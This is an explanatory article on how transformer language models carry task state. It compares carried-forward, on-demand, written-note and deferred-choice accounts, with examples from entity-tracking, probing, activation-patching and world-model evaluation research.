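# Where language models keep task state, and how to test rival accounts from outputs alone

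## What is task state, and what can carry it?

A language model is a program that extends a text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Task state means the facts about a task so far that the next correct output depends on, such as which files the model has edited, how many names it has read from a list, or whose move it is in a game. Researchers disagree about how these facts become available to a model. It might update a summary as it reads, gather the facts only when a question requires them, rely on notes in its own output, or in some cases decide nothing until it answers. Which account is right matters for predicting when a model will lose count in a long document, and for judging whether a model that claims to have chosen a secret number has chosen one.

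### Objects in boxes

In a standard test from Kim and Schuster (2023), the model reads what seven numbered boxes contain, then a series of operations that change the contents, and must say what is in a box at the end. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operations. The table shows the three boxes that the operations affect; the other four hold one object each throughout.

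| Latest sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The last row is the task state when the text ends. No single sentence gives it, so a reader has to work it out. If the next words are "Box 1 contains the", the correct continuation depends on only one cell of that row. Before a box was named, it could have depended on any of them. Tang and colleagues call the whole row the global state and the single cell the local state. A model could answer every question correctly without ever representing the global state.

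What counts as state also depends on the task. If the question had been how many operations the text contains, the state would be the number three, and the peach's location would be irrelevant.

Some questions in this test require no tracking, because no operation involves the queried box and copying from the opening description gives the right answer. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which uses one to twelve operations per text, separates out these cases. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses a harder version, with up to 31 operations and implicit moves like "move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1". That sentence names no object, so its effect depends on what Box 0 held at the time.

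### From text to the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context is all the tokens a model receives when it produces its next token, including its own earlier output. Nearly all of today's large models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information across the sequence, then transforms each position's vector separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

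The mixing step is attention. At each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Intuitively, in the account that *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives, the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what a token offers, and the value for the content it contributes. The output at position *t* is a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

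where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts.

The sums stop at *t*, so a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the boxes example, the activations at the word "watch" can reflect the opening description but not the question. Nothing the model computes while processing the operations can depend on which box the question will name.

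After the last layer the model has a score, or logit, $z_w$ for every token *w* in its vocabulary. These scores become probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

The temperature *T* controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the top candidates. As *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Otherwise it samples a token at random from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The only record of the sampling is the token it produced.

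A chat works the same way. The model receives one long sequence in which special markers separate the user's turns from its own. Anthropic states in its documentation for the coding assistant Claude Code that the model "doesn't remember anything between requests", so the program sends the full context again with every message. Before answering, many current models also write a reasoning trace, a run of tokens that the user often cannot see.

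### The possible carriers

The visible text is the most obvious place for the state. It contains the description and the operations, from which anyone can derive the last row of the table. It may also contain the row itself, if the model spelled it out in an earlier reply.

A reasoning trace can also carry task state, out of the user's sight. A model that writes "Box 1: peach, watch" after the first operation has put part of the state into text it can read later. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that carrying state is the main function of reasoning tokens. It compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word between resets. The person has to leave on the board whatever they will need after the next reset. The words may mean something different to the writer than to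 an onlooker, and the board may not show every calculation. With some models, hidden reasoning is also removed from the context sooner than visible text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide lists newer Claude models that keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, while others strip it when the user sends a new message.

Activations are the third candidate. At the full stop after "Put the watch into Box 1", a model might compute a vector that encodes the box's contents, "peach and watch", even though the token itself is only a full stop.

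The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can't hold the particulars of a task because they stay the same throughout it and across every user's conversation. They can encode what "remove" means, but not that this jar has been removed from this box.

Finally, programs built around a model can keep files, databases or summaries. These affect the model only when something copies their content into the context, and the copy can become outdated. If a user edits a file that Claude Code has already read, the old version stays in the conversation. When Claude Code "compacts" a long conversation, a summary replaces the message history, and any fact the summary omits is no longer in the context.

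### Why the key-value cache adds no information

The model uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens to process each new token. Software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again at every step. The cache can be large. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a 557-megabyte cache for a context of 3,774 tokens in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers.

It is natural to call this the model's memory, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) does so, treating the cache as a memory state that each new token extends. Levy and colleagues describe the same machinery as stateless, with the tokens as the only thing that persists from one step to the next. The two descriptions are compatible. Because attention runs only backwards, the keys and values at position *i* depend on the weights and on tokens 1 to *i*, and on nothing else:

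$$KV_i = F(t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

*Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) proves as a lemma that the model's weights and the token sequence determine the KV cache, so all randomness in the cache comes from the tokens. Anyone who has the transcript and the weights can delete the cache and rebuild it.

Zhang checked the equivalence on Qwen3-4B by comparing a run that loaded a saved cache with a run that processed the text afresh. Under greedy decoding, all 24 generated tokens matched, and the largest difference in any next-token logit was 0.02, about what hardware rounding would produce. This was a small test, with one model on one laptop, but the argument does not depend on it. The match requires the same weights, the same position numbers and full-precision storage. When Zhang rounded the stored numbers to eight bits, only 16 of 32 tokens agreed. The rounded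 cache is still a function of the tokens, because rounding can lose information but cannot add any. Commercial services also rely on the equivalence, and Anthropic tells developers that the response is identical with or without caching.

The cache does save computation. In Zhang's measurements, a step from a stored cache took 8.6 to 49.7 times less computation than processing the text again, and the savings were larger on longer texts.

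The tokens, given the weights, determine the activations. "Is the state in the text or in the activations?" is therefore better treated as a question about when the model does the work and in what form the result is available than as one about where information sits. A model could combine "peach" and "watch" at the full stop after the first operation, where later positions can pick up the result through attention. Or it could wait and combine them at the final "the". Both routes start from the same information, but each position has a fixed number of layers, and any work postponed to the last position has to fit inside them.

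"When" here means a position in the text, not clock time. If a server discards the cache and reprocesses the whole transcript, any summary the model formed at that full stop forms there again.

Recurrent networks and state-space models, a family that includes Mamba, merge each token into a state of fixed size and carry only that state forward, whereas a transformer's cache grows with every token. The state is still a function of the tokens, but later steps can't recover a detail lost in merging unless someone feeds the text in again. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small transformers and state-space models to recall which value went with which key in a list of 32 pairs. Transformers reached 100 percent accuracy once their vectors had 32 numbers or more. Mamba reached 91.25 percent at the largest size, 256, and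 two older state-space designs failed.

### What an outside observer can see

The companies behind the leading commercial models keep the weights private, so outside researchers have to work with what the service returns, which is mainly text. They may not see all the text the model processes. For example, OpenAI describes a request as having a hidden system message before the developer's instructions.

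Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, are more informative than a single sampled answer. They would show whether "jar" was a close second to "clock" for Box 2, but they have become harder to get. Google added them to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. When J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, the reply was that this is the intended behaviour for the 3.X models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities and temperature from requests unless the reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still have but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack.

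Claude models are similarly closed. The interface described in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* ignores requests for log-probabilities. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic also tells developers to omit the temperature setting, and the service rejects prefilled replies, in which the developer writes the first words of the model's answer. A tester has to ask such a model the same question many times and count the answers to learn that it answers "peach" seven times in ten.

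Timing is the remaining signal. A fast response, or a high count of cached tokens on the bill, suggests that the service has recently processed the same opening text. OpenAI warns that people can exploit this by submitting candidate prompts to find out what someone else has sent. Researchers can't use response times or cached token counts to learn what the activations represent.

### Looking inside open models

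When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its activations directly. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Tang and colleagues trained a hundred probes, one per object, to choose among the seven boxes and "not present".

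Probe scores can also mislead. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), an influential 2021 study decoded the states of entities from activations, but Kim and Schuster later showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases. Tang and colleagues faced a similar problem. Most of their hundred objects are absent from any given text, so a probe that always answers "not present" scores well. They therefore separately scored the objects that the text mentions.

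Activation patching tests whether the model uses what an activation contains. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output follows. Arora and colleagues gave models lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" followed by "C", where the right continuation is 3. They corrupted the key in the list, which made the right answer unlikely, and then restored the original activation at one position. Their score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

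$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In nearly all the transformers, restoring the activation at the value (the 3) fully recovered the correct answer, so the model had already linked the key to its value before the query arrived. In the best Mamba models, restoring the activation worked almost entirely at the query, so they made the link only at the last step. On a second task with tree-structured text, Mamba beat the transformer in one setting, 92.19 percent to 80.94 percent, and still did the computation at a different point.

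## What are the rival accounts, and what does each predict?

A language model could update a summary of the task state as it reads, gather the relevant facts when it reaches the question, write notes in its own output or, for something like a secret number, settle on nothing definite until it answers. Researchers have argued for each of these accounts, often with evidence from different tasks, and one model may well do all four.

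### The carried-forward account

On this account the model keeps a running summary of the task in its activations and updates it as it reads. If $s_n$ is the state after event $e_n$, the model computes

$$s_n = u(s_{n-1}, e_n)$$

at or soon after the event, whether or not anyone will ask about it.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early case that language models track the situation a text describes. In their example, a text describes a room where a chest holds a key, then continues "You pick up the key". This implies that the chest is now empty, so a model that tracks the room should not then describe someone taking an apple out of the chest. They borrowed from linguistics the idea of an information state, the set of all situations compatible with the text so far, which each new sentence narrows or changes.

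They worked with BART and T5, two older models whose encoders read a passage in both directions, so the vector at the first mention of a beaker can reflect an instruction that comes later. A model that reads only from left to right can encode updated contents only at or after the update. For such models, Tang and colleagues state a strict version of the account, in which the activations at a single late position should encode the contents of every box, whichever box the question names. Evidence against this version would not rule out a looser one, in which the summary is spread over several positions, such as the latest mention of each box.

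Why would training produce such a summary at all, when the next token seldom depends on the contents of seven boxes? Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the current prediction because it may help later. Training can encourage this, since an error at a late position also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions it drew on. In breadcrumbs, the features that help now happen to be the ones that help later, and the model leaves them behind at no extra cost. To separate the two they built an artificial task:

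$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

At each step the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$. It must return the number if the switch is off, or a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. It can compute each sine when the number arrives and add up the stored results later. Or it can fetch the ten raw numbers and compute all the sines at once, which requires much more of a single layer.

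### The on-demand account

On this account, the facts stay spread over the context, and the model combines them when a question makes them relevant. Tang and colleagues argue for this over the carried-forward account in the boxes task. If they are right, the activations at the end of the text should encode the contents of the queried box but not of the other six.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, makes a related proposal for facts that don't change. Given "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", the question of what Bob eats moves the activations towards an address that stands for "the second fact stated". The model then reads the answer from that fact. Zhou writes the activation vector at the end of question $q$ in context $C$ as

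$$h(C,q) = c_C + a_p + \varepsilon$$

where $c_C$ depends only on the context, $a_p$ is the address of the $p$-th fact and is the same in every context, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. The question supplies the address, and the context supplies the pear.

The earlier positions may still do some computation. According to *All for One* (2025), in mental arithmetic they do general preparation, such as recognising that a token is a number, while the arithmetic itself happens at the last token.

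### The written-state account

On the written-state account, the state that matters is in the tokens the model has produced. Levy and colleagues hold this view of reasoning traces, and Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, compare the tokens to program variables. A token stores an intermediate value, later steps use it, and overwriting it changes what follows. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, propose giving a model a private notebook that software puts back into the prompt at every turn.

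Writing has an advantage that the other accounts lack, because a transformer has no loop inside a single pass. If every update depends on the one before, the state after update $n$ needs the state after update $n-1$ from a lower layer. This is the sequential algorithm in Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, and it uses one layer per update even when the model works as it reads. Some updates combine more cheaply. For shuffles of a set of objects,

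$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

so a model can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover eight shuffles in three layers. Shuffles of only three objects need, in theory, a fixed number of layers however many there are. A written value escapes these limits because it re-enters at the first layer, and the model has its full depth available again.

### The deferred-choice account

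The deferred-choice account applies where no fact in the text determines the answer. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a model asked to think of an object in a game of twenty questions doesn't commit to one, and makes up each answer to fit the answers already given. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) likens this to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which nobody picks a word in advance. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes models as solvers that reconcile each reply with the dialogue after the fact.

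Baldelli and colleagues prove that an agent whose replies depend only on the public transcript can't be faithful to each of two secrets consistent with that transcript, because its distribution of replies is the same whichever secret it supposedly holds. The proof does not exclude a model whose weights always lead it to the same secret. Such a model could, for example, answer as if its secret were 7 in every game without ever writing 7 down.

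### When, and one value or several?

The accounts differ in when the model computes the state and in whether the state is a single value or a probability distribution over values.

| Account | When the model computes the state | One value or a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Carried-forward | While reading, before any question | Either |
| On-demand | At the question | Usually one value, because the text settles it |
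| Written-state | When it writes the note | Usually one value, once the model has sampled the token |
| Deferred-choice | When it samples the answer | A distribution until then |

A carried state can be a distribution because a text may leave things open. In one of the 2021 tasks, about pouring liquid between beakers, the text allows exactly one situation. In another, a text adventure, the player may not yet have discovered whether a key fits a door. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, give the idea a precise form. They use hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each hidden state. This row of probabilities is the belief state $\eta$. It updates as follows:

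$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{t-1}\, T^{(x_t)}}{\eta_{t-1}\, T^{(x_t)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting token $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is the running update $u$ with a distribution in place of a value. Balcells and colleagues caution that good predictions alone don't show that a model keeps a belief state, since a rule that uses only the last few tokens can also predict well.

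A belief state differs from an undecided choice because it involves uncertainty about something already settled, such as whether a key fits a door. If nobody has chosen a number, there is no chosen number to be uncertain about. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, interrupt a guessing game with a side question about which target the model selected, and treat the answer probabilities as its internal belief at that moment. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the side question adds tokens, so the answers show what the model favours after the question, which may not be anything it held before.

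The accounts can also describe different stages of the same task. Tang and colleagues propose that a model marks "jar" as removed when it reads the removal, and combines such marks with the other facts only when it reaches the question. A model writing a reasoning trace needs one of the other mechanisms at every step, because it has to work out each value before writing it. A deferred choice becomes written state once the model names it. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a hidden monologue recording the object would fix the choice from the start.

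### What each account predicts

The table describes each account in its pure form. A dagger (†) marks a prediction stated in a cited work, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Manipulation | Carried-forward | On-demand | Written-state | Deferred-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork one transcript and ask for the state in each branch | Branches agree on one stored value † | Branches agree if the text settles the answer | Branches agree while the note stays in the context † | Branches can name different values † |
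| Put the question before the events | Little change | Fewer errors | Little change if the model can write before answering | The early answer becomes text and binds later ones |
| Add objects or updates | Errors rise with everything the model must store; a fixed value stays equally easy to consult † | Errors rise with the facts that bear on the question or resemble those that do | Longer notes, few extra errors | More earlier answers to agree with, so more contradictions † |
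| Alter the written reasoning | The answer keeps to the original facts | The answer depends on which statement the model retrieves | Later steps and the answer follow the altered value † | The answer follows any value the alteration names |
| Add a second task | Errors rise even if no question concerns it | Errors rise at the question, if the tasks look alike | Errors appear where the notes omit a task | The odds of each answer shift |

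In a fork, every branch starts from the same tokens and therefore the same activations, so a single stored value is the same in every branch. Huang and colleagues reason that if separate branches ask "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, the rates of "yes" should add up to one. Since their branches share an identical transcript, a single stored value implies the stronger result that one number gets "yes" every time and the rest never do. If the model instead retrieves facts from the text when asked, the branches should also agree, apart from sampling errors, because they share that text. A written note makes the branches agree only if the service keeps it, and Baldelli and colleagues argue that a trace the service discards between turns cannot hold the state. If the model has chosen nothing, each branch samples its own value. Shanahan and colleagues expect a regenerated reply sometimes to name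 a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

Giving the question before the events should make little difference to a model that tracks every box, because its summary is the same whichever box the question is about. It should help a model that waits for the question before working out the answer, since that model can then pick out the relevant sentences as it reads them. This benefit should shrink if the model can write before answering, because it can go back over the events with the question in view. If the model has not yet settled on a secret, asking for it at the start makes the model name one, and its later replies can then be consistent with that name.

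Adding objects strains a summary of limited size even if nobody asks about the new ones. For a model that retrieves facts on demand, the trouble is finding the right fact among similar ones. Zhou derives a bound for an edit that pushes the activations towards a chosen fact, and the same arithmetic covers an ordinary question:

$$P(\text{right fact}) \ge 1 - (n-1)\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

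Here $n$ is the number of facts, $d$ the distance from the right address to its nearest neighbour, $\sigma$ the size of the noise, and $\bar\Phi$ the upper tail of the normal distribution. More facts, or more crowded addresses, weaken the guarantee. Adding updates is a poorer test of these two accounts, because both predict that long chains of dependent updates use up layers. Writing notes after each update should avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues instead vary the number of questions about a secret. If the model has stored the secret, each reply takes a single comparison, however long the game has lasted. If it hasn't, each reply has to be consistent with every earlier answer, so the work grows with the number of answers.

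Altering a reasoning trace does not change the activations at earlier positions. A summary formed while the model read the problem therefore survives and should still steer the answer. Under on-demand retrieval, the model has two conflicting statements to draw on, one in the problem and one in the altered note, and the account does not determine which it will use. Under the written-state account, the altered value should carry through, as Zhu and colleagues predict, though they allow for shortcuts. For instance, a model multiplying by 1 can copy the other number and ignore the written carry. If the model has not yet made a choice, no earlier value conflicts with the alteration, so the model should follow it.

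If the model carries a summary, a second task competes for room in it as soon as the model reads that task. If the model retrieves state on demand, the second task has no effect until the question, when its sentences become extra candidates for retrieval. A list of chess moves should then interfere with the boxes less than another set of boxes would. If the model relies on notes, it should fail on whichever task it did not record. If the model defers its choice, nothing is stored for the second task to disturb, but the extra text is part of the context from which the model computes its answer probabilities, so they may change.

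### Why editing the text cannot isolate the activations

Deleting "Put the watch into Box 1" and asking again would not show whether a model has stored the watch's location or goes back to the sentence about it, because the watch should drop out of the answer on either account. Attention runs only backwards, so a change at token $j$ leaves earlier positions unchanged and makes the model recompute every position from $j$ onwards. Any stored summary that included the watch would therefore be recomputed without it.

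Caching doesn't avoid this. The system in *Working Around the Compute Ceiling* (2026) reloads saved activations only when the same bytes appear again, and an edited block has different bytes.

The manipulations in the table differ in how much of the model's computation they change. A fork adds tokens only at the end, so everything the model computed up to that point stays the same. Moving the question to the front changes the activations at every event. If accuracy improves, the model can use advance notice, but this doesn't show what it computes without it. Keeping the activations while removing the text requires access to the model's internals, as in activation patching.

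## What can outputs settle in principle?

Suppose two programs answer questions about objects in boxes. One keeps a table of the contents and updates it after every operation. The other stores the text and rereads it from the beginning for each question. If the two give the same answer to every question after every text, no experiment on their answers can reveal which is which. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson showed how easily a theorist can construct such pairs. Still, a theorem from the 1950s establishes exactly what outputs do determine about a system's memory.

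### Trading representation against process

Some psychologists held that people store mental images in a picture-like form, others that they store abstract propositions about what the image shows. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between these views, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it.

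In Anderson's scheme a function $E$ encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, $T$ transforms one representation into another, and $D$ turns a representation into a response. Now choose a different format, and let $f$ translate every representation in the original theory into that format. A rival theory can then use

$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

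At each step the rival translates its state into the original format, applies the original's operation, and translates the result back into its own format. If $T$ turns $I$ into $J$, then $T^*$ turns $f(I)$ into $f(J)$. Since $D^*(f(J))$ equals $D(J)$, the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus.

The rival may have a simpler way to get the same result than constant translation, which looks like a cheat. In experiments by Cooper and Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. A picture theory might represent the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, turn the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. A propositional theory might represent the letter as a list of line segments with their lengths and angles. To mimic the rotation, it only has to change the angles slightly at each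 step.

This mimicry requires only that the rival format distinguish any stimuli that the original distinguishes, a condition Anderson called the preservation of internal distinctions. The full transcript keeps every distinction, so a language model that consults it when asked a question could in principle mimic a model that carries any summary. A model that carries a summary can mimic one that consults the transcript only if the summary retains everything a question might draw on. For example, a table of box contents doesn't record the order of the operations. A model that correctly answers questions about that order has more than the table, though it might still be carrying a longer summary.

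Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. One of Anderson's fallacies, according to Hayes-Roth, was to assume that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Zenon Pylyshyn, a prominent critic of picture theories, took the main evidence for or against computational theories to be "relative complexity evidence", which is roughly evidence about which inputs take a system more work to process. For example, a program that replays the text should slow down as the text grows, while one that looks things up in a table should not.

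Anderson recognized that to match the original's timing as well as its answers, the rival must complete $f \circ T \circ f^{-1}$ in the time the original takes for $T$. He simply assumed that it could, and conceded that knowledge of physiology might rule this out if anyone had it. We have the equivalent knowledge for transformers. Their fixed number of layers and fixed vector size limit how much work they can postpone to a single position, as in the sum-of-sines task.

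Limited precision can also separate accounts that agree on the correct answers, because they can predict different mistakes at the same accuracy. If a summary packs many states into a few dimensions, some must lie close together, and noise should push the model into a neighbouring state. A model that searches the text should instead pick up a similar sentence by mistake. In the n-back task, however, a model that has lost an item and one that has misread the instruction can give the same wrong answers.

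### Serial and parallel search

Psychologists faced a similar problem in deciding whether people search their memory one item at a time (serially) or check all the items at once (in parallel). In 1966 Saul Sternberg found that reaction time rose linearly with the number of items, and concluded that the search was serial. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explained that parallel processes with limited capacity can produce the same linear increase.

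An example shows how. Let the time to check one item be random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of $m$. A serial search through $n$ items then takes $nm$ on average. If the checks run in parallel, each at full speed, the last one finishes on average after

$$m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

With $m$ at 40 milliseconds and four items, serial search takes 160 milliseconds and this kind of parallel search takes about 83. The parallel curve flattens as items are added, so a straight line is evidence against it. But if the parallel checks share a fixed capacity, each of the $n$ checks starts at $1/n$ of full speed, and the remaining ones speed up whenever one finishes. The first check then finishes after $m$ on average, the next after another $m$, and the average total is again $nm$. The distribution of total times is identical to the serial one, so collecting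 more of those times can't distinguish the two searches.

Townsend pointed out that a flat curve can be strong evidence for parallel processing, whereas a rising one shows only that capacity is limited. Similarly, if a language model's accuracy falls as a text mentions more objects, the fall doesn't distinguish the carried-forward account from the on-demand account, because both predict it.

A better test slows each of two parts of the task, alone and then together. Suppose each part takes 100 milliseconds and a manipulation adds 50 to either one. If the parts run one after the other, the total goes from 200 to 250 with one part slowed and to 300 with both. If they run at the same time and the response waits for both, the total goes from 100 to 150 with one part slowed, and slowing the other as well adds no further delay. Townsend reports proofs that independent parallel processes always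 give such less-than-additive delays when every part must finish. The test requires each manipulation to affect only its own part. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, add that researchers must also consider when the search stops, whether the parts influence one another, and how capacity changes with load. Some of these methods use accuracy instead of time, which suits language models better.

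### Defining state by what can follow

Automata theory deals with machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, and its current state and the next symbol fix its next state. Let $L$ be the set of strings it should accept. Two prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $x$, including the empty one,

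$$s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L$$

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise $L$ exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Two prefixes therefore lead to the same state of that automaton exactly when no continuation separates them.

An example task is to accept strings of 0s and 1s that have an even number of 1s. The table shows which strings are accepted when each of four prefixes is followed by each of four continuations.

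| Prefix | Nothing added | Add 1 | Add 10 | Add 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 11 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| 1011 | reject | accept | accept | reject |

The rows for 0 and 11 match, and would for any continuation, because a prefix affects the total's parity only through its own parity. The rows for 1 and 1011 match for the same reason. The prefixes fall into two classes, so the smallest machine has two states. It switches state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

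A machine needs at least two states, because if it were in the same state after 1 and after 11, it would have to give both the same verdict. The same reasoning applies to any deterministic system. If a continuation separates two histories, something in the system must differ between them. But the system can also differ internally between histories that no continuation separates. A program that counts all the 1s is in different states after 11 and 1111, even though no continuation makes its verdicts differ. A program that stores the whole string and checks it at the end also has the same two classes.

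The classes depend on which continuations are allowed, just as the state in the boxes task depends on the question. Two stories that put the same objects in the same boxes through different operations are equivalent unless the allowed questions include how many operations there were. The number of classes gives a lower bound on memory. With ten objects, each in one of seven boxes or removed, there are $8^{10} = 2^{30}$ arrangements, so a system that answers from a carried summary alone needs at least 30 bits. A transformer can store less than this because it can reread the text.

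Predictive state representations, which come from reinforcement learning, define the state of a process by the probabilities of future observations, with no reference to hidden variables. This definition suits language models because they output probabilities. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the probability of another head after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The histories HT and TH are in the same state because they give the same predictions for every future sequence. HT and HHTT both give one half for the next toss, but they are in different states, because after one more head the probability is 3/5 in the first case and 4/7 in the second. Comparing only the next-toss predictions would miss this difference.

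*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) applies the same construction to an agent's own behaviour. Write $A$ for the agent's actions and $O$ for what it observes. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent when

$$\Pr(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:}, h) = \Pr(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:}, h')$$

for all future observations. If the agent is a language model, $O$ is the text it receives and $A$ is the text it writes. A variant counts only the futures that the environment can actually produce. The choice matters in practice, because a model may treat two histories alike on ordinary continuations and differently on strange ones.

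### Taxi rides, board games and seating plans

Researchers often checked whether a model had learned the rules of a domain by counting how many of its next tokens were legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this test failing badly in a game where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the height of each column. When each column can hold a thousand discs, a model that picks columns at random without tracking the board still makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states. Most pairs of boards allow the same next moves and differ only in which long continuations are legal.

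Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. They treat a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. For two prefixes they look at the boundary, the shortest continuations accepted after one prefix but not after the other. Let $B$ be the true boundary between the two states, $\hat{B}$ the model's boundary, and $\Delta$ and $\hat\Delta$ the full sets of continuations that are valid after the first prefix only, in truth and according to the model. Then

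$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat\Delta|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap \Delta|}{|\hat{B}|}$$

The distinction test uses two prefixes that lead to different states, and reports both numbers. The compression test uses two prefixes that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty and any continuation the model accepts after only one of them is an error. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after one prefix, checked them after the other, and scored the pair zero if there was any mismatch.

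The main experiment used transformers trained on rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Training rides | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
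|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three models score almost equally well on the established tests, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-route model were truly the shortest. Their scores differ much more on the new tests. The random-walk model almost always told different states apart, but for half the states it treated two routes to the same place differently. On the compression test, which checks for this failure, it scored 100 percent when continuations were one token long, so the failures appeared only with longer continuations.

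The researchers also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of that model's rides. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they corrupted correct rides at the same error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, which suggests that the model's mistakes were not random.

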